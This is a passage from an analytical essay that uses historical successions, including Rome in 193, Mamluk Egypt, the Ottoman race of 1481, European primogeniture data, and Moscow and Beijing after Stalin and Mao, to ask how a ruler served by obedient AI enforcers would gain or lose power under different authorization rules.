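A wider comparison suggests that Egypt was not just an unlucky case. In *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, Blaydes and Chaney (2013) compared how long monarchs ruled in Western Europe and in the Islamic world before 1500. Reigns were about equally long in the two regions in the eighth century, but after that Christian kings lasted longer and longer compared with Muslim sultans. In a 2011 draft, Blaydes and Chaney found that European rulers were the less durable group in 800, and that the later increase in European stability coincided with the arrival of feudal institutions.

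Blaydes and Chaney argue that after the fall of Rome, European kings could not afford foreign mercenaries, so they raised their armies from nobles who held land. Those nobles had troops and could act together against a king who abused his power, so he had a reason to bargain with them and their property became more secure. Sultans inherited stronger bureaucracies from the lands that the Muslims had conquered. They relied on slave soldiers imported from outside the Muslim world, a practice Blaydes and Chaney call "mamlukism", and so had less need to bargain with local notables.

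A soldier with no land or relatives nearby can turn only to his master, so the sultans' method looks safer. A passage in Blaydes and Chaney's article calls the mamluk "such a superb instrument of his master's will" for this reason, but adds that losing his obedience was all the more disastrous. A sultan whose mamluks turned against him had few other people with both the means and the motive to defend him.

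The timing fits this account but does not prove it. The comparison covers only two regions, which differed in many other ways. European kingdoms were also adopting inheritance by the eldest son during these centuries, and a king who inherits young may reign longer even if he faces just as many plots.

A ruler with AI enforcers would need local elites even less than a sultan with mamluks did, so nobody could bargain with the ruler over property or the law. If Blaydes and Chaney are right, that freedom shortened sultans' reigns, because the soldiers who freed them from the nobility could also depose them. Enforcers that never defected would remove that danger, and the ruler would have a sultan's freedom and more security than any king.

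### Which parts of the guardianship dilemma disappear

The soldiers who protected Pertinax and Berke Khan from rebels and crowds could also depose them, a problem known as the guardianship dilemma. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine, 2022) sets out to revise older theories of how rulers respond to it. In those theories, rulers prioritize preventing coups unless they expect a strong threat from outsiders, in which case they accept the risk of a coup and build a competent army.

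Paine points out that soldiers can also be disloyal by doing nothing. If a crowd or a rebel movement attacks, the army can stand aside and let the ruler fall. A competent army is especially likely to do this, because it can often survive intact under the next government. Paine therefore thinks rulers fear a competent army mainly because it has little reason to save them, and less because it might stage a coup. Such an army has a strong reason to fight for the ruler only when a radical movement threatens to destroy the whole elite, officers included.

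An example with invented numbers, much simpler than Paine's own model, shows the logic. Suppose an army gains 1 if it saves the ruler, 1 if it stands aside and the new government keeps it, 2 if it succeeds in a coup, and nothing otherwise. A competent army has an 80 per cent chance of defeating the uprising, a 90 per cent chance of being kept by a moderate new government and a 30 per cent chance of succeeding in a coup. For a weak army, these chances are 50, 30 and 10 per cent. Either army has only a 10 per cent chance of being kept by a radical government. Multiplying each gain by its chance gives the value of each choice to the army.

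| Army and uprising | Defend | Stand aside | Coup | What happens to the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent army, moderate uprising | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Falls, because the army stands aside |
| Weak army, moderate uprising | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Survives half the time |
| Competent army, radical uprising | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Survives 80 per cent of the time |
| Weak army, radical uprising | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Survives half the time |

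Against moderates, this ruler is better off with the weak army, which has nowhere else to go. Competence pays only against radicals.

The three middle columns measure what the army wants, so they would not apply to enforcers with no interests of their own. Such enforcers would have no pay to compare and no future under the next government to protect. Only their chance of defeating the uprising would matter, so the ruler should always prefer the most competent enforcers available. Paine's second kind of disloyalty, standing aside, would disappear, because it appeals only to somebody who expects to be there afterwards.

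The prize for a coup is still worth 2 to any human being who can pass the enforcers' test, and more competent enforcers make it easier to keep. The dilemma now concerns the people who can give the enforcers orders, rather than the enforcers themselves. A ruler can no longer reduce it by keeping the enforcers weak without becoming weaker too. This all assumes that the enforcers have no interests. If an AI system had acquired goals of its own in training, there would again be numbers in all three columns.

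### Replaying 193 and 1277

Suppose first that Rome's enforcers had used personal authorization and obeyed only Pertinax. Laetus could not have executed anyone in the emperor's name, and no guardsmen would have marched into the palace. If Pertinax had died anyway, the enforcers would have obeyed no one, so neither Sulpicianus nor Julianus could have bought their support.

But Pertinax would probably never have ruled, because the enforcers would have belonged to Commodus and would still have been carrying out his orders after the conspirators killed him. When news of the murder reached the provinces, many governors imprisoned the messengers because they suspected that Commodus had invented the story to test them. Enforcers bound to one person would need to be just as suspicious, since anybody who could persuade them that their master was dead might be able to take them over.

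In Egypt, AI enforcers bound to Baybars alone would have taken orders from no one after he died, including Berke Khan in Cairo, Bilik in Damascus and Qalawun. Human mamluks in that position soon found new leaders, but the machines would have kept guarding the citadel and the roads under Baybars's instructions. Bilik would have gained nothing by hiding the death unless he could imitate the sultan's face and voice.

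With AI enforcers, Baybars could have prevented this by registering his son as the next person to obey, which would have achieved what the oath of 1264 was supposed to. The 20,000 troops sent north would have obeyed Berke Khan, whoever led them, and he could have arrested Qalawun and Baysari whenever he liked. A warning would have helped them only if they had somewhere to run. When the governor of Damascus rebelled against Qalawun a little later, he wrote to the Mongols and urged them to invade Syria, but rebels against a world government would have no foreign power to turn to. Berke Khan alienated his father's most powerful commanders within two years, but he would probably have reigned for decades because the AI enforcers would have kept obeying him.

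Credential authorization helps whoever is closest to the ruler. The plot against Pertinax needed two hundred men willing to enter the palace and a whole camp willing to accept the result. If the enforcers had obeyed a code, one trusted official with a copy could have done the same alone, and a handful of palace guards, like those who made the arrests in Beijing in 1976, would have been more than enough. Bilik was in an even better position, because he was with the sultan when he died and the heir was some 600 kilometres away. He allowed the throne to pass to the son, but if he had held the code, the succession would have depended entirely on that decision.

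An auction would be less likely, though, because a buyer could not be sure that the seller had kept no copy of the code. Julianus, according to Herodian, promised more money than he had, and the guards could punish him by refusing to fight. A seller who had handed over the only copy of the code would have no way to make the buyer pay. Pertinax's killers also wanted an emperor who would not avenge him, and a plotter who held the code could be most certain of escaping revenge by ruling in person.

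Under office authorization, the result in Rome would have depended on whether the enforcers required the Senate's vote to be free. If they had only counted votes, they would have accepted Julianus in March and Severus in June. If they had required a free vote, they would have rejected Julianus on the first evening, and the guards could not have sold the throne. The enforcers might also have had to reject Pertinax, because he had won over the camp before the Senate chose him. In Egypt, they would have had to weigh an oath and a diploma in favour of Berke Khan against a long record of commanders taking the throne for themselves. They would probably have followed the oath and diploma, with much the same result as if Baybars had registered his son.

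### Nobody left to march on Rome

The guard's choice lasted only 66 days because other armies existed. The legions on the Danube had their own commander, had taken no part in the murder or the sale, and could reach Rome. If Julianus had bought a code that every enforcer on Earth obeyed, the crowd in the Circus would have had no other army to call on, and Severus would have been a provincial official with no soldiers to lead against the new emperor.

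A world government could divide its enforcers into separate forces with separate masters, so that one force could overthrow a ruler installed by another, as Severus's army did. But those masters would also be potential rivals for power. After taking Rome, Severus fought Niger for the eastern half of the empire. Cassius Dio puts the dead on Niger's side at 20,000 in the battle of Issus alone. Byzantium, which had supported Niger, held out under siege for three years, and its inhabitants ate soaked hides and finally one another. With AI forces on both sides, fewer soldiers might die, but the people living between them would still be in danger.

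The senators who welcomed Severus as a rescuer fared little better under him. He swore not to put any of them to death and had the Senate pass a decree confirming it, but he went on to kill many of them, including the senator who had drafted the decree.

He was able to get rid of the old guard because he had other soldiers to surround it with. No outsider could surround the enforcers of a world government, so replacing them would require either an order they accepted or the help of the people who maintain them.

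## Hereditary succession: the Ottoman princes and Europe's kings

Hereditary rule limits the choice of ruler to one family but does not always determine which member comes next. Any son of an Ottoman sultan could inherit, so in 1481 two brothers fought for the throne, and the soldiers in the capital had the most influence on who won. Most European kingdoms came to pass the throne to the eldest son, and their kings then lost it by force far less often. This rule looks well suited to AI enforcers because they could identify an eldest son without judging anyone's motives.

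### The race to Constantinople

Sultan Mehmed II died on 3 May 1481 at Gebze, near Constantinople, after a short illness. His two surviving sons were governing provinces in Anatolia, Bayezid at Amasya in the north and Cem at Konya in the south. Hattox (2002) explains in *Qaytbay's Diplomatic Dilemma* that an Ottoman prince stayed alive by winning over senior officers and officials, preferably before his father died, and then reaching the capital quickly.

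The grand vizier, the sultan's chief minister, wanted Cem to reach the capital before Bayezid. He hid Mehmed's death and sent Cem a message, but Bayezid's followers intercepted the messenger, according to CoinsWeekly's *The sorrowful life of the Ottoman Prince Cem*. The janissaries found out, rioted and killed the vizier. They had political reasons to oppose Cem. The Ashmolean's *A.8. Bayezid II (1481-1512)* describes Cem as his father's favourite, who meant to continue Mehmed's strict government and conquests, while Bayezid led those who were tired of both. A new acting vizier put Bayezid's young son Korkud on the throne to hold it for his father, who arrived later in May. Bayezid also gave the janissaries a generous bribe, according to EBSCO's *Reign of Bayezid II and Ottoman Civil Wars*.

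Cem seized the city of Bursa, minted coins in his own name and offered to divide the empire. Bayezid refused, and defeated him at Yenişehir around 20 June. Cem fled to Cairo, where the Mamluk sultan Qaytbay gave him presents and a lavish robe but stayed seated to receive him, because standing would have meant greeting him as a fellow sovereign.

After a second failed campaign in 1482, Cem took refuge with the Knights of St John on Rhodes, who made him a hostage. Bayezid paid about 40,000 ducats a year, first to the knights and later to the pope, to keep his brother locked up. In 1490 he also promised not to attack Rhodes, Rome or Venice. The janissaries had settled the succession in three weeks, but foreign powers profited from Cem's captivity for more than twelve years, until he died in Italy in 1495.

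### Killing the losers, then confining them

Mehmed had tried to prevent this sort of trouble. When he took the throne in 1451, he sent a man to strangle his infant half-brother in the bath, and he later made the practice law. In the translation in History Today's *Heads Will Roll*, the son who inherits the throne ought to kill his brothers for the sake of world order. In the legal historian Ekrem Buğra Ekinci's translation, in *The History of Fratricide in the Ottoman Empire*, killing them is merely acceptable. AI enforcers would need to know which reading is right, because if killing the brothers were a duty, they might do it without waiting for an order.

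The law did not settle which son should inherit. In Ekinci's account, it let the luckiest and most powerful prince take the throne and then remove the others. The Ottomans had experienced the alternative after a disastrous defeat in 1402, when an earlier sultan's sons fought one another until 1413.

Ekinci counts 60 executed princes in the dynasty's history. Sixteen had rebelled, seven had tried to, and the other 37 were killed for the sake of public order. He argues that these killings helped the empire survive, and many Ottoman jurists approved of them. Some modern scholars consider them an abuse of Islamic law because they punished innocent people for crimes that somebody might commit later.

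Even an innocent prince was dangerous, because soldiers could threaten to replace the sultan with him. The Austrian ambassador Busbecq reported that when a sultan refused the army's demands, the men would cry "God save your brother". AI enforcers would not threaten a ruler in this way, so under them most of those 37 princes might have lived.

Public opinion turned against royal fratricide after Mehmed III had 19 of his brothers strangled. His son Ahmed I came to the throne in 1603, aged 13 and childless, and let his brother Mustafa live. Sparing him was prudent as well as kind, because Mustafa was the only other heir. When Ahmed died in 1617, the imperial council passed over his sons, the eldest of whom was 13, and chose the 25-year-old Mustafa. The throne then began to go to the oldest male of the dynasty, a rule the constitution of 1876 confirmed.

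Princes no longer learned to govern in the provinces. They waited in a part of the palace called the cage, where their education usually ended at puberty. Ekinci adds that reigns became shorter, because sultans were older when they took the throne. Because several princes survived, the soldiers could also choose between them. They deposed Osman II in 1622 and restored Mustafa, who lost the throne again the following year.

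### How Europe's kings kept their thrones

Kokkonen and Sundell compared succession rules using data on 961 monarchs of 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They distinguished election, agnatic seniority (the ruler's eldest brother inherits) and primogeniture (the eldest son inherits). They classified each state by its written law or settled procedure, or by custom if it had neither. They counted a new law only if at least one succession had followed it and the new monarch had survived a year. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him, forced him to abdicate or killed him in a civil war.

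| Succession rule | Monarchs | Deposed | Average reign | Average age gap to successor | Depositions per 100 years of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years | 0.7 |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years | 4.0 |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years | 6.3 |

The last column is a rough estimate, calculated from the other columns by dividing the share deposed by the average reign. Primogeniture compares even better on this measure than on the raw shares, because kings under primogeniture ruled for longer and so had more time in which to be deposed. Kokkonen and Sundell found that the risk of deposition at any moment was 63 per cent lower under primogeniture than under election, holding religion, parliaments, foreign threats and the age of the state constant.

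Perhaps only kings who were already secure could impose primogeniture. Kokkonen and Sundell tested this by comparing each country only with itself over time, and the risk was still about two thirds lower when the eldest son inherited. That rules out permanent differences between countries as the explanation, though a dynasty might still have adopted the rule just as it was growing stronger. Their coding may also make primogeniture look slightly safer than it was, because they did not count a new law that failed at its first test, and most states that changed their rule moved towards primogeniture.

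The economist Gordon Tullock argued that nobles stay loyal to an ageing king if they know who will reward them after he dies, so they want a definite heir. That heir may try to take over early (the crown prince problem), but a son has less reason to do so than a brother of nearly the king's age, because the son is likely to outlive the king by many years. Monarchs succeeded by brothers were about four times as likely to have been deposed as those succeeded by sons. Some of that difference must arise because rebels who overthrow a king have good reason not to crown his son.

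The son's patience depends on his father being mortal. If medicine ended ageing, an heir might have to wait for centuries, and his youth would no longer make him a safe choice.

### Sons of modern dictators

*Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (Brownlee, 2007) also tested Tullock's argument outside monarchies, using data on 258 rulers since the Second World War who had held power for at least three years. A son could have succeeded in 22 cases. Five of the seven rulers who predated their ruling party prepared a son for power, and all five sons took office. Only three of the fifteen rulers whose party came first passed power to a son.

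Brownlee concludes that elites accept a ruler's son when they have no experience of choosing a leader through a party and fear a struggle over the succession. There are few cases, however, and rulers who predated their parties may have secured their sons' succession because they were stronger. With AI enforcers, even an old and well-organized party could block a son only if the enforcers' test for recognizing a ruler took the party's choice into account.

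In North Korea, a son and then a grandson succeeded the founder. *North Korean Autocracy in Comparative Perspective* (Song and Wright, 2018) finds no other modern dictatorship, outside the monarchies, where this has happened. After a stroke in August 2008, Kim Jong Il began arranging for his third son, Kim Jong Un, to succeed him. *Elite Management Before Autocratic Leader Succession* (Goldring and Ward, 2023) examines all 1,573 public events that Kim Jong Il attended between 1994 and 2011, along with the careers of the 230 officials who appeared with him. After the stroke, he was more likely to invite party officials, who had been outside his mostly military inner circle. Goldring and Ward argue that he was building a group of supporters whose careers would depend on his son.

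When Kim Jong Il died in December 2011, the Hoover Institution observed that his son Kim Jong Un had not been fully groomed to succeed him, and Victor Cha, a former White House adviser, predicted that the regime would not hold together. It survived, and within two years Kim Jong Un had purged his uncle and a leading general.

An heir with AI enforcers would not need such a group. With them, Kim Jong Il could have registered his son as successor in an afternoon, and the officials would have had nothing to offer in exchange for promotion. The uncle and the general might have been safer, since neither could have threatened the new leader.

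### Replaying 1481

Suppose that AI enforcers had replaced the janissaries and all other soldiers, and that Mehmed's empire covered the world. Mehmed has died at Gebze, the grand vizier is hiding his death, and both sons are hundreds of kilometres away.

Under personal authorization, the outcome would have depended on whether Mehmed had registered a successor. He favoured Cem, so if he had registered one, Cem would probably have become sultan, and intercepting the messenger would only have delayed the news. But his law left his sons to compete for the throne, and if he had registered no successor, the enforcers would have accepted neither son.

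Credential authorization would have put the grand vizier in the strongest position, if he could get the dead sultan's code. He could have used it himself or sent it to Cem. If he had sent it, anyone who took it from the messenger could have commanded the whole world, and Bayezid's followers could have passed it to Bayezid or kept it for themselves.

Enforcers using office authorization would have had little law to apply, because both sons were eligible. They might have followed custom and accepted the first prince to take the throne in the capital, who was Korkud, aged about eleven. In reality, he gave up the throne when his father arrived, as the officials who enthroned him had intended. If the enforcers had treated his enthronement as final, he would have commanded them for life, and his father would have been his subject.

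Bayezid would probably have won under quorum authorization, since several leading officials supported him and two had married his daughters. If nine officials had shared the authority and an order needed approval from five, Cem could not have divided the empire without winning over some of Bayezid's supporters. If an order needed only four, each brother might have found four officials to approve his orders.

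Under a world government, the loser would have had no Cairo or Rhodes to flee to. If Bayezid had won, he could have had Cem killed within days. That would have spared his subjects the campaign of 1482 and saved him the ransom. Even in the real case, exile protected a loser only while his refuge was beyond the sultan's reach. Cem's son Murad lived on Rhodes until Suleiman the Magnificent conquered the island in 1522 and executed him.

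### What makes a birth rule easy to automate

Under primogeniture, the enforcers would have accepted Bayezid, the elder brother, as soon as they knew that Mehmed was dead. The intercepted message would not have mattered, and nobody would have needed to race to the capital. The political scientist Jørgen Møller, writing on OUPblog, says that primogeniture removed the dangerous gap between one king and the next, hence the cry "the king is dead, long live the king". AI enforcers could make the succession literally immediate by transferring their obedience to the heir as soon as the ruler dies.

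Everyone would know decades in advance who the heir was, and the enforcers could use that time to learn to recognize the heir's face, voice and DNA. The heir would not need an army, an office or a code while waiting. Bayezid, by contrast, needed supporters in the capital before his father died, and a prince who has supporters can use them to take the throne early.

DNA tests would settle some disputes that the Ottomans could not. After the defeat of 1402, one of the sultan's sons, Mustafa, disappeared. More than a decade later, a man using his name raised an army in the Balkans, and the court called him an impostor. Recent research suggests that he was the real Mustafa. If so, a DNA test would have supported the rebel's claim.

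A parentage test also cannot show which identical twin was born first, or whether an embryo frozen before the ruler's death should count as an heir. The enforcers would need rules for such cases. They would also need a trustworthy sample of the ruler's DNA to compare with, because anyone who could replace that sample could pass off another family's child as the heir.

The enforcers would also need a complete list of the ruler's children. South Korea's intelligence service regards Kim Jong Un's teenage daughter as his likely heir, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea trying to learn if Kim Jong-un has a son* (2026). The Korea Times' *N. Korean leader believed to have child younger than his known daughter* (2026) reported that in December the service was still checking whether she had an older brother, though it believed he was not in a position to succeed. If he exists, enforcers that applied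 primogeniture strictly would obey him and ignore the heir his father had prepared.

A fixed line of succession creates its own danger, because every relative knows exactly whose deaths would bring them to power. A prince who murdered his way to the throne used to need soldiers and nobles who would accept him. AI enforcers that checked only birth and death would accept him automatically. Excluding murderers from the line would help, but somebody would have to decide who was guilty, and a false accusation could remove an innocent heir.

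### Children, missing heirs and unfit rulers

The eldest son may be a child. Henry III became king of England in 1216 at the age of nine, and a regent, the elderly knight William Marshal, governed for him. Marshal fought a civil war in which the French crown prince tried to take the throne, and the regency made political concessions, including reconfirming Magna Carta. Møller calls child heirs the weak point of primogeniture and says they almost always brought instability. The figures on depositions only partly reflect this instability because Kokkonen and Sundell treat a regent as the servant of the child who holds the title, so a boy could count as a secure king while adults fought over who would govern for him.

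If a child inherited power, the AI enforcers would have to take orders from somebody until he grew up. If they obeyed the child, real power would go to whoever lived with him and told him what to say. If they obeyed a regent, the regent would have a ruler's full power and a strong reason to keep it. In Egypt, Qalawun kept it by replacing the seven-year-old sultan in his care.

The enforcers could limit a regent more strictly than any medieval council did. They could refuse orders to change the line of succession or harm the child, and stop obeying the regent on the heir's eighteenth birthday. A regent could still bring the child up to be dependent and easily led. Nobles forced concessions from Henry's regency, but they could not force any from a regent whom the enforcers obeyed.

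Child heirs would probably be rare, since a ruler with good medicine and no fear of a coup would usually die old. A ruler who died at 90 might leave an heir of 65.

The ruler might also change the line of succession. Peter the Great of Russia gained the legal right to name anyone he liked as his successor, and Montesquieu blamed the arbitrary succession for "a thousand revolutions". AI enforcers might prevent revolutions, but the succession could still change whenever the ruler quarrelled with a child. The designers could prevent this by making the enforcers reject any change to the line, but then nobody could pass over a plainly unfit heir.

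Even a fertile family may run out of heirs. The Capetian kings of France passed the crown from father to son for some 300 years, but their direct male line ended in 1328. French nobles then chose a cousin, Philip of Valois, over the English king Edward III, who was the last king's nephew through his mother. AI enforcers could reach the same answer only if their succession rule already covered nephews, cousins and descent through women.

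A hereditary regime that lasted for thousands of years would eventually have no eligible heir. If each generation had a 1 per cent chance of producing none, the chance of this happening at least once in 100 generations would be about 63 per cent. Letting more distant relatives inherit would make this less likely, but could give control of the world to a stranger who had never expected to rule.

Incapacity is harder to deal with, because enforcers can follow the rule exactly and still end up with a disastrous ruler. Many contemporaries thought Sultan Mustafa mentally unfit to govern, and he was deposed twice. Enforcers that looked only at his age and ancestry would have obeyed him until he died. The designers could add a test of fitness, but whoever ran the test would have some power to choose the ruler, which a birth rule is supposed to prevent.

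### Whether Europe's stability would carry over

A world ruler whom nobody could depose would gain little from the main benefit of primogeniture that Kokkonen and Sundell found. Primogeniture would still make the transfer of power more orderly, because the enforcers would know whom to obey next.

European nobles had their own reasons to accept primogeniture. In Tullock's theory, they support the heir because he will need them and so will keep rewarding them. An heir with AI enforcers would not need them, so the handover could be just as peaceful without giving anyone outside the family a reason to welcome it. Nobles could also still depose a king, which the subjects of such an heir could not do. Domestic opponents deposed about one in six kings under primogeniture. Nobody has shown that these were the worst kings, but the others knew that they could be deposed too.

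The data are less clear on whether this power to resist made thrones more stable. Across countries, Kokkonen and Sundell found that monarchs in states with parliaments faced about half the risk of deposition that other monarchs did. When they looked only at changes within each country, that difference disappeared, while the effect of primogeniture remained. This suggests that the succession rule itself contributed to stability. But they counted a state as having a parliament if one met even once in a century, which is a poor measure of whether nobles could stand up to a king. Blaydes and Chaney also found that European reigns had begun to lengthen centuries before primogeniture became common, which fits their view that armed nobles made kings bargain.

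Foreign enemies also helped to spread primogeniture. All eleven states in the data that kept to election or agnatic seniority throughout lost their independence, mostly to invaders. Of the 19 that always used primogeniture, ten survived to the end of the period and only Mallorca fell to conquest. Primogeniture seems to have made kings more vulnerable to foreign enemies at first, perhaps because it put inexperienced rulers on the throne. It seems to have become an advantage only after two or three centuries.

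A world government would have no neighbours that could exploit a weak heir, or whose success could persuade it to change its succession rule. It could have a long series of incapable rulers without losing any territory, while its subjects suffered the consequences.

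## Designated successors: Moscow in 1953 and Beijing in 1976

A ruler who can choose the heir need not leave power to a child or an incompetent son. But an heir whose position depends on the ruler's choice can lose it if the ruler chooses someone else, and may act to prevent that. Stalin died in 1953 without an agreed heir. Mao Zedong named several heirs, and the last of them, Hua Guofeng, took over in 1976. In both countries, armed men arrested some of the ruler's closest colleagues within four months of his death.

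### Why rulers hesitate to name an heir

Elizabeth I of England refused to name a successor. According to OUPblog, she told the Scottish ambassador that the English always disliked whoever governed them and kept "their eyes fixed upon the person who is next to succeed". She feared that an heir would not wait to take power, which John Herz later called the crown prince problem. Gordon Tullock thought that announcing an heir was itself dangerous. *Successor’s Dillemma* (Li, Yu and Zhang, 2015) quotes his warning that a formally anointed successor has a strong motive for assassinating the dictator and "reasonable security that he will get away with it". After the ruler's death, the successor would decide whether anyone investigated it.

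Most autocrats avoid the risk of naming a successor. Lee (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of Authoritarian Leadership Succession*, found that authoritarian regimes had a formal successor about 21 per cent of the time between 1966 and 2023. That is surprisingly low if heirs protect rulers from coups, as Frantz and Stein's results suggest.

In *The Prince*, Konrad and Mui (2015) use a game-theoretic model to work out when a king benefits from naming an heir. Naming a prince creates a challenger who is better placed than anyone else to overthrow the king, which they call the elevated threat effect. It also creates a barrier effect, because any other challenger now has to defeat the prince as well as the king. The king benefits when the barrier effect outweighs the elevated threat effect.

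An invented example, much simpler than their game, shows how close the choice can be. Suppose two dukes each have a 10 per cent chance of overthrowing the king in a given year, so his chance of surviving the year is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. If he names one duke as heir, suppose that duke's chance of overthrowing him rises to 15 per cent and the other's falls to 3 per cent. The king's chance of survival is now 0.85 × 0.97, or about 82 per cent, so he is slightly safer. If the heir's chance had risen to 20 per cent instead, the king's chance of survival would have fallen to about 78 per cent.

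Lee disputes the assumption that the heir will defend the king. The heir may use his new power against the king, and the duke the king passed over may strike before the heir grows too strong. In the example, the other duke's chance could rise instead of falling. In Lee's own model, naming an heir protects a ruler only in a narrow range of cases.

AI enforcers would make both effects almost irrelevant. They would already block any duke, and an heir who didn't command them would be no more dangerous than a duke. The ruler would name an heir mainly out of concern for what happens after their rule ends.

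### Why suspicion peaks midway

*Last step to the throne* (Zhou 2021) models how the relationship between ruler and heir changes as the ruler ages. The heir has power *S*, from 0 to 1, and institutions such as primogeniture give the heir extra protection *w* when the ruler dies. Once the ruler has named an heir, each period of the game goes as follows.

1. The ruler may die, with a probability that rises over time. The heir then takes the throne with probability *S* + *w*, up to a maximum of 1.
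2. If the ruler lives, the heir gains power, either quickly or slowly.
3. The heir may rebel, and wins with probability *S*.
4. If the heir stays loyal, the ruler may dismiss the heir.

An heir gains *R* by becoming ruler and loses *b* through dismissal or a failed rebellion. If a rebellion succeeds with probability *S*, it is worth *SR* − (1 − *S*)*b* to the heir, while dismissal is worth −*b*. Rebelling is therefore better by *S*(*R* + *b*), which is positive however small *S* is. An heir who is certain of dismissal should rebel even with very little chance of winning. The ruler has to watch for this, so fear can set the two against each other even if the heir is not greedy.

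Conflict between the ruler and the heir is most likely in the middle period, when the heir has become strong and the ruler is still healthy. It is unlikely at the start, because the heir is weak, and near the end, because a dying ruler has little time left in power to protect and would endanger the regime by dismissing the heir. The heir can try to reassure the ruler by gaining power slowly, but cannot stop gaining it, because members of the elite gather around the next ruler without encouragement.

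Chinese history shows why heirs feared dismissal. Zhou counts 27 crown princes who lost the title after 221 BC, and the reigning monarch or the next one executed 21 of them. Custom protected the claim of an heir who was the son of an empress. Emperors came into conflict with 4 of these 46 heirs, compared with about a fifth of other heirs. This fits the model's prediction about *w*, though four conflicts are very few, and the comparison does not test the claim about timing.

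Liu Shaoqi, Mao's first heir, had been second in rank for 20 years when Mao purged him in 1966, according to the Financial Times. Red Guards beat him, and he died in captivity in 1969, according to the Lowy Institute's *After Xi*. That year Mao named the defence minister, Lin Biao, as his successor. In September 1971 Lin fled the country and died when his plane crashed in Mongolia.

Lin's case fits Zhou's model less well. He already had a following in the army when Mao chose him, and the model predicts early conflict when a healthy ruler names a powerful heir. But Mao was 75, and the model predicts that rulers become more tolerant by that age. *The Successor's Successor* instead explains the conflict as a dispute over who would follow Lin. Lin's health was so poor that Mao regarded him as a stopgap and proposed the Shanghai radical Zhang Chunqiao as next in line. Lin promoted his own son,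 Lin Liguo, and at least tolerated the private armed force that Liguo built inside the army.

### Moscow: the police against the army

*Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (Torigian, 2022) examines the struggles that followed the deaths of Stalin and Mao. Torigian rejects the idea that soldiers and police in such regimes carry out orders as if each came "on a card spit out of a little box". The rules were too weak for them to tell which orders were legitimate, so they had to take sides. AI enforcers that obey a code would carry out orders much as the quotation describes.

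In October 1952 Stalin attacked two of his oldest colleagues, Vyacheslav Molotov and Anastas Mikoyan, and put younger men into a new party leadership. According to Torigian, historians agree that he meant to liquidate the older leaders. A stroke prevented it. Molotov later said that Stalin "did not leave a successor." On 5 March 1953, while Stalin was still alive, the leaders met and divided the posts among themselves. Lavrenty Beria nominated Georgy Malenkov as premier and took charge of the interior ministry, with its police and troops.

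Beria's colleagues shared most of his policies, but they feared his police, his archives and his listening devices. Nikita Khrushchev was then a less prominent member of the leadership. In Time's *Khrushchev*, he recalls that even the leaders' bodyguards obeyed Beria, and that Beria's men would be sitting in the next room and could arrest everyone. Khrushchev won over Malenkov and then recruited General Kirill Moskalenko, who commanded the air defences. Ten more generals and marshals joined them, including Georgy Zhukov, who believed that Beria had once tried to have him arrested.

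The officers seized Beria at a meeting in the Kremlin on 26 June, and tanks drove through Moscow. They kept him in a military bunker so he could not contact his forces. The arrest broke party rules, and Beria never got to defend himself before the Central Committee, the larger body to which the leaders formally answered. The new leaders had him tried in secret and executed in December.

Little of this was known abroad. The Commonwealth Relations Office's *Downfall of Beria* (1953), a telegram to British high commissioners three weeks after the arrest, describes the evidence as fragmentary and conflicting. A CIA study later reported that a secret party document accused Beria of moving two police divisions into Moscow for a coup, which the army had countered. But the accusation came from the men who had overthrown him, and Beria's letters from prison suggest that the arrest took him by surprise.

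### Beijing: the guards choose a side

Mao died on 9 September 1976. Hua, his latest choice as successor, was already premier and first vice-chairman of the party. Hua's main rivals were Mao's wife, Jiang Qing, and three allies, Zhang Chunqiao, Wang Hongwen and Yao Wenyuan, whom their opponents called the Gang of Four. They probably had no plan to overthrow Hua and thought that quarrelling with him would only limit his power. Jiang had tried to win friends in the army, without much success.

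Hua turned to Marshal Ye Jianying, the defence minister, and to Wang Dongxing, who controlled the unit that guarded the leadership. On 6 October the guards arrested all four.

| | Moscow, June 1953 | Beijing, October 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Forces on the losing side | Beria's police, interior ministry troops and the leaders' bodyguards | A militia in Shanghai, far from the capital |
| Forces on the winning side | Army officers under Moskalenko and Zhukov | The guard unit under Wang Dongxing, with Ye's support in the army |
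| Whose agreement the plot needed | Khrushchev, Malenkov and the officers | Hua, Ye and Wang Dongxing |

Mao's choice made Hua the leader but did not win him the generals' respect. At an army celebration in August 1977, the whole crowd stood to applaud when a giant portrait of Deng Xiaoping, who had returned to work less than a month before, appeared on the stage. The party leadership called the episode a serious political incident in a notice that staff officers mocked. Torigian quotes a general's son who said commanders thought of the new leaders, "Who do you think you are?" Deng displaced Hua over the next few years.

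### Replaying 1953 and 1976

Under personal authorization, Stalin's enforcers would have had no new master, because he had registered no heir. They would have kept carrying out his last orders. If he had already ordered the arrest of Molotov and Mikoyan, the enforcers would have arrested them after his death, and nobody could have canceled the order.

Hua would have been far more secure, provided Mao had registered him as his successor. He would have had complete command from 9 September, without needing Ye or Wang Dongxing, and the applause for Deng would have made no difference. Hua might have ruled China until he died in 2008.

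If the enforcers had obeyed whoever held a code, the outcome would have depended on who was in the sickroom. The leadership put Malenkov, Beria and Khrushchev in charge of Stalin's papers as he lay dying, and another colleague complained that Malenkov and Beria kept to themselves upstairs. If the code had been among those papers, whichever of the three found it first could have had the other two arrested. In Beijing, both Mao's wife and the commander of his guards would have had a good chance of finding such a code.

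Office authorization might have prevented both arrests, since neither followed the party's rules. It could also have upset the arrangement of 5 March 1953, when Malenkov and his colleagues, without the required approval of a party congress, abolished the inner leadership Stalin had appointed. Strict enforcers would have kept recognizing Stalin's appointees, including the younger men whom the older ones were pushing out.

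After Mao's death, the party's highest committee had four members, with Hua and Ye on one side and Wang Hongwen and Zhang Chunqiao on the other. A quorum of three for any order would have produced a deadlock, because neither pair could have acted without a defector from the other. If two approvals had been enough, each pair could have ordered the other's arrest.

Khrushchev could only move against Beria's police because the army was a separate force, with commanders who disliked Beria. If a single force had done the work of both, whoever controlled it would have had nothing to fear from Moskalenko, the general who led Beria's arrest. Under a world government, Lin Biao would also have had no foreign country to flee to.

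### An heir who can only wait

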